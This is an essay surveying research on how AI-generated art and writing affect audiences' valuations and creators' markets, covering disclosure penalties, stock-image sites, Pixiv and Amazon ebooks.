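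People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may decide that a person made it because they enjoy it. Chen and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in Porter and Machery's data on poems, where readers rated each poem before guessing whether a person wrote it. For each extra point on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that the author was human. But something else, such as a sense that the author meant something, could have led readers both to rate a poem higher and to guess that a person wrote it.

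In the summer of 2025, a band called The Velvet Sundown reached about a million monthly listeners on Spotify within weeks, and the band then acknowledged on its profile that the music was made with AI. Many of those listeners probably heard the songs on playlists and never wondered who was playing. For people who do care, finding out later can spoil the work. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an image, then rated it lower after learning that AI had made it.

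People can also mistake human work for AI work. In 2026 the artist SHL0MS posted a real Monet with the signature cropped out and said it was an AI picture in the style of Monet. The post drew more than 600 critiques of the picture's colour, depth and light, according to AInauten News' *What Makes AI Art Worth Collecting?* (2026). SHL0MS sold a digital token recording the exchange for just over $40,000.

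### What an AI label does to ratings

Experimenters can measure how beliefs about who or what made a work affect its ratings by showing everyone the same work and varying only what they say about its origin. The drop in ratings when people are told that AI made the work is called the disclosure penalty.

The largest such study of writing is *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, who ran 16 experiments on 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read a poem or story and were told either that AI had written it or that a person had. They rated the writing 6.2% lower on average when told it was by AI, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary by Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. The penalty did not reliably shrink when the researchers changed the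 story's narrator, gave the AI a name and a face, or described it as a tool that people use.

One of the experiments involved 1,572 readers and five short stories that had won prizes in competitions held between 2018 and 2022. Ratings fell by 0.39 points when readers were told that AI had written the story, and by the same amount when they were told that a person had written it with AI's help. A novelist who says she had a model tidy her dialogue may therefore lose as much in readers' ratings as someone who generates a whole book.

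Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty mainly to perceived authenticity. Whenever they measured authenticity and adjusted for it, the penalty disappeared. That is suggestive, but readers rated the story's authenticity and its appeal in the same sitting, so a general distaste for AI could have lowered both ratings. Most of the experiments described the human author only as "a participant in a prior study". We can therefore learn little from these experiments about what a favourite author's name is worth, which could be much more than 6%.

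In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis of experiments, de Rooij (2025) found that labelling pictures as AI-made had a small negative effect on how people perceived basic features such as colour (16 measurements) and on ratings of beauty, liking and emotion (94 measurements). The effect on ratings of meaning, creativity and skill was moderate (49 measurements).

"Small" and "moderate" usually refer to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, an earlier study by researchers at Columbia University, 119 participants each rated 28 images, half randomly labelled as human-made and half as AI-made. The overall *d* was 0.51, and the largest effect was on how expensive an image seemed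 (0.57). But the average gap between the labels was only 0.18 points on the rating scale. Because each person rated images under both labels, *d* divides that gap by its standard deviation across participants, about 0.35 points. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about three participants in ten did not rate the AI-labelled images lower.

The penalty also depends on the audience and setting. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that de Rooij found the bias was much weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. De Rooij also pointed out that many experiments present AI as an autonomous artist, although artists mostly use it as a material. He thinks resistance may fade, as it did with photography. The writing experiments found no consistent differences by age, so it would be unwise for either side to rely on a generational shift.

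At least one experiment, reported in *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found that labelling short fiction as human or AI had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or on whether people would recommend the story. But people guessed that a story labelled human had taken about two and a half hours to write, and one labelled AI far less. The more effort they imagined, the more they enjoyed the story, even when they believed that AI had written it. This fits Dutton's idea that audiences respond to an achievement, and it suggests that showing people how a work was made could matter more than labelling it "human".

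Surveys suggest a much stronger preference for human-made art than these experiments do. In *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 Americans to name their favourite work of art and imagine learning that AI had made it with no human involvement. More than 62% said they would like it less, 32% said nothing would change and nearly 5% said they would like it more. 81% said human and AI art differ in emotional value. Respondents were thinking of works they had been attached to for years, such as *The Starry Night* or the Beatles' music, whereas participants in the experiments were reading a poem for the first time. The survey may therefore better predict how people respond to art they are attached to, and the experiments how they respond to art they come across in everyday browsing.

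### From ratings to purchases

People who rate a story lower when told that AI wrote it may still pay to read it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 people and a story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the American author Jason Brown. Half the participants were told that Brown had written the story, and the other half were told that ChatGPT had. Everyone read and rated the first half of the story. To read the ending, they then said how much of their participation payment they would give up and how long they would spend copying out text.

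The group who knew the story was by AI rated it as more predictable and less authentic, but they offered as much money and time as the others and spent as long reading. Almost 40% of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by AI. In *Would you read a story written by a machine?* (2025), their account of the experiment, Abel and Johnson describe this gap between what people say they prefer and how they behave as an urgent question for people in creative jobs.

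The study used one story and involved only a few dollars. Participants named their price halfway through, when curiosity about the ending may have made them indifferent to who wrote it. People choosing a book in a shop, before they start reading, might respond differently.

*Valuing AI Art* (2026), a research plan filed in June, describes a better test. Groups of four people bid real money for small art prints or haiku mugs, knowing whether AI or a person made the picture or poem. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. The researchers chose pictures and poems whose origin people cannot guess, so any difference in bids should come from the label.

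Until such results exist, the best estimate is that an AI label lowers strangers' ratings by a few per cent and perhaps has no effect on small purchases. An effect of that size is far too small to offset the price difference between a £200 drawing and a generated one. To protect many jobs, the premium for human-made work would have to be much larger than these experiments suggest, at least for some goods, and Imas has argued that it will be.

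### Why human work might become more valuable

Imas's essay *What will be scarce?* (2026) opens with Starbucks, which spent years automating its coffee-making, then decided that this had been a mistake and hired more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups and better seating led customers to stay. Imas concludes that something will remain scarce even if machines can make nearly everything, and that economists should start by asking what it is.

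The next step in the argument links prices to jobs. Suppose a household spends £27,000 a year on things machines can make and £3,000 on things it wants from people, such as concerts, restaurant meals and a pet portrait. If automation halves the price of everything machines can make, the household can buy what it bought before for £16,500 and have £13,500 left over.

As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on some goods, such as toothpaste, and a larger share on others, which economists call income-elastic. This is partly why spending and jobs moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services. If the household puts a third of its spare money into things made by people, its spending on them rises from £3,000 to £7,500. More people could then make a living from such work, even though machines have become better at everything else.

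Imas expects human-made goods to be among the income-elastic ones because they are exclusive. People want some things more when others want them and cannot have them. Machines cannot satisfy that desire by producing more, because an item that everyone owns no longer sets anyone apart. A person's time is limited, so the things a person makes stay scarce.

Imas and the economist Kristóf Madarász had already found evidence of this desire in auctions. When they barred some people at random from bidding, the remaining bidders offered substantially more, and the seller could expect to earn more than by admitting extra bidders. The effect vanished when bidders knew that the excluded people wanted the item less. Imas and Mandel then tested with art whether the maker matters. Exclusivity raised the value people placed on a human-made work by about 44%, and on an AI-made work by about 21%.

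A print that people value at £100 when anyone can have one would be worth £144 if it were exclusive and made by a person, or £121 if it were exclusive and made by AI. This is good evidence that scarcity and human authorship reinforce each other. But AI work still got roughly half the benefit of exclusivity, so a company could sell limited editions of generated pictures. These increases are percentages of what people already thought a work was worth, so an illustrator can't use them to predict whether a client will start from £100 or £2.

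The argument about exclusivity is weaker for creative work that makes money by selling many copies. Exclusivity suits a painting, a commission or a front-row seat, but novelists and recording artists want to reach as many people as possible, and nobody values a paperback because others could not get one. Writers would have to rely on readers' interest in them as people, which the art experiment did not measure.

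The household may also have no money to spare if automation lowers its wages along with its bills, in which case the gains would go to whoever owns the machines. Painters could still do well by selling to a few rich patrons, as they did in Renaissance Florence, but the profession would be much smaller. Even households with money left over might prefer to spend it on housing, health care or travel.

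### Proving that a person made it

Buyers can pay a premium for human work only if they can recognise it. De Cooman (2025), in *EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion*, warns that undisclosed AI work could erode the art market in the way George Akerlof described for used cars in 1970. Akerlof argued that when buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), the bad ones can drive out the good.

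Suppose buyers on a website would pay £200 for a drawing by a person and £20 for a generated one, but cannot tell them apart. If half the drawings are generated, a sensible buyer offers the average, £110. An illustrator who needs £150 to cover her time leaves the site. The share of generated drawings goes up, buyers offer less, and more illustrators leave, until only generated drawings remain, selling for £20. Buyers who wanted a human drawing and illustrators who could have made one both lose out.

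The disclosure penalty makes this worse, because sellers who use AI can avoid lower ratings by keeping quiet about it. Software that detects AI writing is unreliable, and missed nearly all of the excerpts from fine-tuned models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark that authors can put on their books after signing a declaration. The mark allows minor uses of AI such as spell-checking, and relies largely on authors' honesty. Camera and software companies have developed Content Credentials, a system that attaches a signed record to a file showing how it was made and edited. The record can disappear when someone takes a screenshot, and its absence does not show that AI made the picture.

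Without a certificate, some sellers can still show that a person made their work. A potter at a market stall can throw a bowl in front of customers, and an illustrator can film herself drawing or sell the paper original. These methods also show buyers the effort involved, which Todasco and Cesare found was associated with enjoyment. Writers have little to show, since a video of someone typing proves almost nothing.

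### Live events and the few who fill them

A live performance is probably the strongest proof that a person is involved, and several writers see it as a refuge from AI. *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) notes that a record 159 million people went to events run by the promoter Live Nation in 2025, when its revenue passed $25 billion. Imas asks whether anyone would pay $6,500 to see an AI perform an album as good as Taylor Swift's *Midnights*. But concert revenue was climbing long before generative AI, so the record year is weak evidence that cheap machine-made music sends people to concerts. Concerts may not even need the performers to be there. Since 2022, audiences in London have paid to see digital avatars of ABBA sing with a live band, though much of the attraction is the audience's attachment to the four real people.

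The money from live music goes mostly to stars. The economist Alan Krueger calculated that the top 1% of performers took 60% of concert revenue in 2017, up from 26% in 1982. Fans who want a relationship with an artist tend to choose one they have heard of, and each fan has limited time and curiosity. In chess, similarly, Carlsen earns a good living from a game that computers play better, while most strong players teach for a living or have another job.

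Sales of AI art are similarly concentrated. Christie's 2025 auction of such works, *Augmented Intelligence*, raised $728,784, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). Refik Anadol, an artist whose data paintings have appeared at the World Economic Forum, accounted for $277,200, or 38%. Collectors bought this work from named people with careers and exhibitions behind them. That supports Imas's belief in the value of a maker's story, but gives little reason to expect the same benefit for an illustrator without one.

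### Advertising and background music

For much commissioned work, the audience never learns who made it. *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, reports six studies on whether people prefer human or robotic labour. The preference for human labour was stronger for things people buy to express something about themselves. In Knowledge at Wharton's *What Jobs Will AI Replace?*, Puntoni links this to uniqueness, which people seek in symbolic goods but hardly value in functional ones, where it can even be a drawback. A wedding song is symbolic, while the music in a dentist's waiting room is functional.

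Advertising falls in between. According to MIT Sloan, Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found that people who knew the source favoured content created by humans but showed no aversion to AI-generated content. An advertiser could respond by using AI without disclosing it, or by hiring people and publicising that choice. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* reports that some clothing, cookware and beauty brands advertise their content as human-made. It also reports that McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made Christmas advertisement after a backlash, and that Coca-Cola drew criticism for its AI holiday visuals.

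These cases show that the disclosure penalty can apply to advertising when millions of people see a campaign and know how the company made it. Both campaigns also ran at Christmas, when advertisers sell warmth and togetherness. A plumber's leaflet or a bank's explainer video gets no such scrutiny, so the client has little reason to pay extra for a human maker.

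## Illustration and photography

Stock-image sites license ready-made photographs and illustrations to businesses, bloggers and journalists. A reporter writing about petrol prices, for example, searches for a picture of a woman filling up a car and downloads one of the results. These sites show what buyers do when human-made and AI pictures are offered side by side.

### A stock-image site lets AI in

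Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image sites, which they do not name. Its buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and every image costs the same. A buyer with a $30 subscription for ten images pays $3 for each, and the artist receives about $1 of that.

In December 2022 the site announced that sellers could offer labelled AI images, and it began accepting them about six months later. Because of copyright worries, it kept AI out of "editorial" images, which show real brands or accompany the news. A search for "tennis ball" could now return AI images, while a search for "Starbucks" still returned mostly human-made ones.

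Goldberg and Lam made a difference-in-differences estimate by treating 1,841 search terms as separate small markets and using the 395 brand names among them as the comparison group. Both groups share the site's prices, search engine and subscribers, so a slump in advertising budgets should affect both. They followed similar trends before the announcement, but 82% of new images in the brand markets sold, compared with only 24% in the others. The comparison would also overstate the damage if photographers switched from subjects such as tennis balls to brands such as Starbucks. Goldberg and Lam reweighted the brand markets to check for this spillover and got much the same results.

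They have since revised their estimates. The newest are in the abstract of a talk Goldberg gave in May 2026, listed in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

| Outcome | All images | Human-made images |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality of new images | +10% | +2% |

Suppose the site had been making 100 sales. Afterwards it makes about 182, with 72 of human-made images and 110 of AI images. By this rough arithmetic, about a quarter of the AI sales replaced sales of human-made images and the rest were extra. Some of the extra buyers may have come from rival sites, which would have lost those sales.

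AI and human-made images cost the same, so price cannot explain why so many buyers chose AI images. Buyers could also see the labels and filter out AI images. If most of them had been willing to pay even slightly more for human-made images, sales of those images should have held up better. Presumably, many buyers found an AI image that suited them better, or came across one first because there were so many.

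Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a model trained on images from before the change to predict from an image's content whether it would sell. Given one image that had sold and one that had not, the model scored the sold one higher about 72% of the time. A 10% rise in quality therefore means that new images looked more like the ones that used to sell. It does not measure what an art director would think of them. Goldberg and Lam suggest that human-made images improved slightly because the weaker artists left.

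In 2025 they reported that AI had made the images on offer more varied, while the human-made ones had become slightly less so. They measured variety by how far new images were from the market's old average, so a large cluster of similar AI images far from that average would raise the measure. In the 2026 abstract they instead emphasise that AI images are heavily concentrated in a small part of the range of possible images, which may limit their value to buyers. They add that human artists have responded by moving into niches. The concentration of AI images resembles the sameness that researchers have measured in AI stories.

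### Who lost and who gained on the site

The site gained sales, buyers got more choice, and newcomers could use image generators to enter a market that had been closed to them. Human artists' sales fell faster than their output, so each new human-made image was less likely to sell. Some of the 29% fall in the number of artists offering human-made work could be due to artists switching to AI, since the 2025 version counted artists by what they uploaded each month.

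The 2025 version compares losses in markets made up mostly of images of people with losses in other markets. Images of people need a signed release from the person shown, which is a problem for AI-generated faces that may resemble real people. Human-made output fell by about 17% in the markets for images of people, compared with 23% elsewhere, but sales of human-made images fell by about 30% in both.

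Goldberg and Lam also warned that small niche markets were especially at risk because AI output grew fastest there. But by their estimates, sales of human-made images fell less in the smaller markets (about 23%) than in the larger ones (38%), although the share of new human-made images that sold fell further in the smaller markets. Niches seem to have given human artists some protection, which fits the later finding that these artists moved into them.

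Goldberg and Lam could not measure how much income anyone lost, because their data show whether an image had ever sold but not how often. A photograph licensed 500 times counts the same as one licensed once. About 73% of the images had never sold, so many of the artists who left may have been earning very little from the site.

Goldberg and Lam's 2025 paper uses data that end in 2024, and AI images have kept arriving since. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports a count by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke, who found about 313 million AI images on Adobe's site and 342 million others. The AI images had accumulated in about three years and the others in twenty. In PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites ‘Unusable’* (2025), one designer says that AI images get past the filter meant to exclude them and that she notices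 their flaws only when she starts editing. Another reports spending twice as long sorting through results. In Goldberg and Lam's model, a site that fills up with poor images can drive its buyers away. Sales were still rising in their data, which suggests that this had not happened by the time the data ended.

### Anime illustrators and comic artists

Pixiv is a Japanese site where people post anime- and manga-style art. Viewing is free, and artists earn money from viewers who subscribe, pay for requests or buy books. Artists there compete for attention more than for individual sales.

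On 3 October 2022, Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its subscription writing tool. It drew anime much better than earlier generators and cost $10 a month or more. By November, 22% of new illustrations on the art-sharing site Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used that gap to estimate the generator's effect on artists already on the site, comparing about 675,000 illustrators with about 60,000 comic artists between April 2021 and March 2023.

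Fewer than 0.5% of these artists made AI their main tool. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90% of the AI pictures. The newcomers who relied on AI uploaded about 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as an established illustrator.

After the launch, illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer posts than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as the comic artists'. For human-made posts alone, the drop was 11.3%. Attention fell much more. Bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures, dropped by about 30% per illustration. Illustrators who live on subscriptions were therefore getting much less in return for each picture.

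Among established creators on Pixiv, a human-made illustration received about 75 bookmarks a month while it was new, and an AI one about 63, so viewers don't seem to have preferred individual AI pictures. P3 could therefore be partly true on Pixiv, with viewers noticing and favouring human work. Illustrators could still lose out, because AI users post so much and viewers have limited time.

Illustrations lost more bookmarks where there was more AI work. Much of the art on Pixiv is fan art of a franchise such as *Pokémon* or the video game *Genshin Impact*, and Kim and colleagues compared the monthly number of AI posts about each franchise with the number of illustrations people had posted about it before. They estimate that if AI posts amounted to 50% of the old monthly total for one franchise and 10% for another, bookmarks per illustration would fall to a level about 38% lower for the first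 than for the second. The relationship for uploads was much weaker and could be due to chance.

The most prolific 1% of illustrators, who had been posting more than 12 times a month, cut their uploads by about 15%. Illustrators who mostly linked to sites where they sold work cut theirs by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for the rest. The less productive half uploaded about 7% more than before, possibly because some used AI to sketch or touch up their work, though Kim and colleagues call this speculative. They think earlier studies, which followed successful artists and found falls of 21 to 38%, overstated the effect on artists in general.

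The study covers only six months after the launch, because Pixiv changed its AI rules in May 2023. It contains no data on earnings or on what artists posted elsewhere. If some viewers tired of AI pictures and turned to comics, the gap in bookmarks would partly reflect the comic artists' gain.

Comic artists were safer because a comic's characters must look the same in every panel, which NovelAI's generator could not guarantee. Kim and colleagues asked it twice for the same character playing guitar in a business suit, and the two pictures differed in the shirt's colour and buttons and the guitar's fittings. Either picture would work as a single illustration, but a comic reader would notice the shirt change between panels.

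Developers have since worked on this weakness. In March 2024 Midjourney began letting users supply a picture of a character as a reference for new ones, and in August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, advertising its ability to keep a character the same across pictures. Consistency is still imperfect, as some of the AI agents' failures on the Remote Labor Index showed. But comic artists now have much less protection than in 2022, and the Pixiv data end too early to show how this has affected them.

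### Artists who change or withhold their work

Illustrators on Pixiv also changed what they drew. The 15% whose usual subject tags AI users had adopted most began to avoid those tags. Illustrators whose franchises were most affected spread their work over slightly more franchises. Like the stock artists who moved into niches, they were looking for areas with less competition from AI.

Other artists reacted to a platform's decisions about AI before AI had taken any of their audience. Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose studied two Chinese art sites in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*. Lofter opened an AI tool for making profile pictures in March 2023 and withdrew it two days later after artists protested. Graffiti Kingdom had banned AI art the month before. The researchers compared each group of artists with others who had joined a few months earlier,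 after both had spent the same length of time on the site.

The Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that activity on Lofter dropped by more than 15%, and that the most popular artists cut back more than others. The researchers estimate a smaller drop of roughly 7 to 11% over a six-month window, but uploads had still not recovered by the end. On Graffiti Kingdom, uploads rose by about 2 to 3%, even though the ban had removed the AI pictures. Only 7% of the complaints on Lofter concerned the tool itself. Most artists were worried about being replaced, the quality of AI art or copyright.

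Something similar seems to have happened on the stock-image site. Goldberg and Lam (2025) estimate that human-made output had already fallen by about 14% in the six months between the announcement and the arrival of the first AI images, and was down about 20% afterwards. Much of the apparent crowding out by competitors may therefore have been artists leaving in anticipation or in protest.

Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, studied photographers who learned that their pictures would be used to train AI. In August 2020 the free photography site Unsplash released a dataset based on 25,000 nature photographs, which anyone could use commercially, including for AI. The site's database selected them fairly arbitrarily from pictures its editors had featured, so photographers whose work it didn't select are a reasonable comparison group. Photographers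 whose work was in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% less each month. People with professional equipment cut back more, as did those with several pictures in the dataset.

The Unsplash photographers did not change how much they posted on Instagram, so they had not stopped taking pictures. A fall in uploads to one site, whether Unsplash, Lofter or Pixiv, is therefore weak evidence that people are making less art. The Unsplash photographers were also giving their pictures away, so the study measures their willingness to share, not their income. The reaction grew stronger when more capable image generators became well known.

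Platforms have tried to limit the conflict. According to *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), Pixiv introduced compulsory labels, a filter and separate rankings for AI work in October 2022. In May 2023 it banned using AI to imitate a particular artist's style, and banned all AI work from Fanbox, its subscription service.

### Which kinds of picture are most at risk

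Losses are clearest in generic stock images. Buyers of a picture of a tennis ball or a smiling office worker rarely care who took it. The photo-agency trade body CEPIC reports in *The Silent Collapse* that Getty Images' revenue from creative stock fell by 4.5% in 2024. One year's figure from one company is weak evidence about AI, but it is consistent with Goldberg and Lam's estimates.

Getty's editorial revenue grew that year, probably helped by an Olympics and an American presidential election. News pictures also have a lasting advantage, because a newspaper needs a photograph of the flood that happened, and somebody has to have been there with a camera. They are one of the few kinds of image for which P1 and P2 plainly hold. Goldberg and Lam's study can't show how well editorial photographers are doing, though, because it uses the brand markets as its benchmark.

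The effect on character drawings is harder to judge. Fan art on Pixiv lost attention, but the market for character commissions in China grew after someone leaked NovelAI's image model, which had been unavailable there. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) compared these commissions with wallpaper art, which an anime generator could not easily produce. The average price of a character commission fell, but the lower prices attracted enough new buyers that both orders and total revenue rose. The higher revenue may not have gone to the same artists, however.

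Some of these clients want a person to do the drawing. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes digital art commission communities where artists suspected of using AI have to prove themselves by drawing live, which would be unnecessary if buyers cared only about the picture.

None of these studies covers commissioned portraits or gallery art. A family that hires a wedding photographer wants a record of its own wedding, which no model can supply. Business headshot work is less secure because apps can now make a headshot from a few selfies. Image generators threaten gallery sales less than commercial work because collectors pay for a name and an original, but many painters rely on commercial work between sales.

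Marketplace studies also miss clients who never visit a marketplace. A café owner who generates her own poster doesn't appear in the data, nor does the illustrator she might have hired. Goldberg and Lam think private generation matters less for stock sites, because buyers go there for pictures with clear rights. In their 2025 estimates, however, sales of human-made images had already fallen by about 13% before the site accepted any AI ones. They attribute this to artists uploading less, which gave buyers less reason to visit. But Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were already public, and buyers making their own pictures would also have reduced sales. Advertisements on freelance sites are more likely to reflect the loss of clients who no longer need an illustrator, and those for image work also fell after these tools arrived.

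## Books and other writing

Amazon is the book trade's closest equivalent to a stock-image site. It sells more than two-thirds of the world's ebooks, and authors can publish there without an agent or an editor. Amazon requires them to declare text that AI generated, but not text that AI only helped with. It does not show these declarations to buyers, so readers have no label for filtering out AI-generated books, as customers of the stock site could with AI images.

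### More books, with fewer readers each

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted the English-language ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases averaged about 107,000 in 2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases of travel books grew ninefold and romances threefold, while the literature and fiction category grew only about 30%.

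Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how many of the books contained AI text by running 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through Pangram, a commercial detector. They counted a book as AI unless Pangram classified its preview as fully human. The AI share was close to zero until the end of 2022, then averaged 23% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025, passing 60% during 2025. A cruder method gives a similar result. If people had kept releasing 107,000 books a month, AI would account for the other 193,000 of 300,000 monthly releases, or 64%.

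Most AI books have few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel use a book's number of ratings, adjusted for how long it has been out, as a stand-in for its sales. AI books would be expected to get 61% fewer ratings over six years than human-written books from the same category and month. They were also rated about 0.2 stars lower.

Much of this gap reflects who uses AI. In eight smaller subcategories where Reimers and Waldfogel could follow authors from one book to the next, AI books drew about 89% fewer ratings than other books in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025. For books by the same author, the gap was only about 35% in 2023 and 29% in 2025. Authors who first published after 2022 used AI in more than 40% of their books, while returning authors used it in about 10%. Among returning authors, the least successful used it most. The same-author gap may still exaggerate how much AI hurts a book, since authors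 may use it mainly for projects they care less about.

### What the extra books are worth to readers

A falling average sounds bad for readers, but nobody has to read the average book. Economists measure readers' gain as consumer surplus, the value people get from what they buy beyond the price they pay. In the simplest version of the model that Reimers and Waldfogel use, surplus is proportional to

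ln(1 + Σ exp(δ))

where δ is a book's quality, meaning whatever makes people choose it, Σ adds up all the books on offer, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. Since exp(δ) grows very quickly, the better books dominate the total.

Suppose readers can choose between two novels by people, of quality 2 and 0. Their surplus is the log of a sum that includes exp(quality) for each novel and 1 for the option of reading neither, so it is ln(7.39 + 1 + 1), or 2.24. AI then adds four novels, one of quality 0 and three of quality −3. Average quality falls from 1 to about −1.2, but surplus rises to ln(10.54), or 2.36, because the first AI novel adds 1 to the sum and the other three add 0.05 each. Readers are about 5% better off, and most of the gain comes from the first AI novel.

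Reimers and Waldfogel base their estimates on a version of the model in which books compete more closely with one another than with other ways of spending time. They find that AI books raised the surplus from each year's new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure could range from 3% to 10%, depending on how closely books compete with one another. In the paper's first version, published in January before they had run the detector, they suggested a long-run gain of 25% to 50%. In the latest revision, now called *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they describe the gain as modest. The influx of AI books improved only the releases below the top 200 in each category each month.

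This formula always counts an extra book as a benefit to readers, because exp(δ) is always above zero. It leaves out the time readers spend getting past bad books, a problem similar to the one designers complained about on Adobe Stock. The calculation also covers only new releases. Readers can choose older books too, so AI must have improved their whole range of choices by less than 7%.

Consumer surplus also excludes authors' income. Reimers and Waldfogel looked at authors separately by counting the books released by people who debuted between 2010 and 2022. Their output held steady until mid-2023 and then rose. According to the latest version of their paper, these authors' output without AI stayed stable, so the increase came from books containing AI text. Established authors on Amazon apparently did not reduce their output, unlike human artists on the stock-image site and Pixiv.

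### What the extra books cost authors

Authors can publish as many books as before but earn less from each. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime. (Three of them also ran the experiment with fine-tuned imitations of famous authors.) They took a random sample of 14,419 ebooks released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding titles that hardly sold, and obtained daily sales data from one of the five biggest publishers. They ran the full text of every book through Pangram. The table covers sales up to 90 days after release, including pre-orders.

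| Share of the text that Pangram flagged | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% (light) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% (substantial) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

By these figures, a book with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as a book with none. Books with light AI text sold nearly as well as the average book, so modest AI help does not seem to put readers off, at least when they don't know about it.

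Substantially AI-written books accounted for almost no sales in early 2023 and about 20% of sales by spring 2026. They also took places near the top of the weekly rankings that Chakrabarty and colleagues made of the sampled books in each genre. Books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the genres and months where AI books were rarest, and about 63% where AI books were most common. The rankings cover only the sampled books, so they don't show which books were on Amazon's own bestseller lists.

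Most authors who rely heavily on AI depend on publishing many books. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report on a romance writer known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel. A few AI books do far better. The top earner in the sample brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, before Amazon's cut.

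Kindle Unlimited seems to make things worse for human authors. Subscribers pay a monthly fee to borrow as many enrolled books as they like, and Amazon pays authors from a shared fund based on the number of pages read. Books with no AI text had a smaller lead over substantially AI-written books in genres with more enrolled titles, where the gap was 8.5 percentage points narrower in sales and 8.4 points narrower in revenue. Subscribers who start a dull AI novel lose time but no money, and those who would pay extra for a human author cannot do so by borrowing. However, genres with many enrolled titles also differ in other ways, and the sales data do not separate borrowing from buying.

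The main evidence that human authors lost money is a comparison of books released in 2023 and 2025. In seven of eight genre groups, the average book with no AI text earned less in its first 90 days if it was released in 2025. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived last and earnings per book rose by 35%. This pattern fits what Chakrabarty and colleagues call dilution, in which each book earns less as more substitutes enter the market. But earnings in fantasy may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI, and without data from before 2023, they cannot tell whether that year's books earned unusually well.

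Another of their findings is weaker than it looks. Between the first quarter of 2023 and early 2026, the number of books selling copies grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it began with very few titles. Because books usually sell best when they are new, the number of titles selling copies would have grown faster than revenue as older books accumulated, even without AI.

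Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how much of each book consists of borrowed phrasing. They searched for strings of at least five words, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture", that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. These strings covered 41.6% of the words in the 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 37.2% in the 200 top-earning books with none, and 19.1% in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. On this measure, human-written genre bestsellers are much closer to AI books than to prize-winning fiction, which may be one reason AI books have sold so well in this market.

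### Two measures of displacement

Both studies find that the typical AI book sells much worse than a human one, though some sell well. They seem to conflict on displacement mostly because they measure different things. If a romance novelist keeps publishing three books a year but her income from each falls from £4,000 to £3,000, a study of revenue per book would show the 25% drop, but a count of releases by established authors would show no change.

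The studies also cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel include travel guides, self-help and titles that nobody bought, while Chakrabarty and colleagues study only fiction with some sales. This helps explain why the fiction study finds substantial AI text in 20% of titles when the broader study finds AI in about half of 2025's releases. The broader study has three years of data from before ChatGPT was widely used. The fiction study starts in 2023 but runs into 2026, when AI books' share of sales was highest.

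Findings on human-written books still conflict. Reimers and Waldfogel find that these books attracted about as many ratings per title in 2025 as before, but Chakrabarty and colleagues find that books with no AI text earned less. Genre fiction may have suffered more than the rest of the market because its fans read many similar books, which AI supplies cheaply. The ratings also might not reflect a fall in price. Sales data for the same genres since 2020 would help resolve the conflict.

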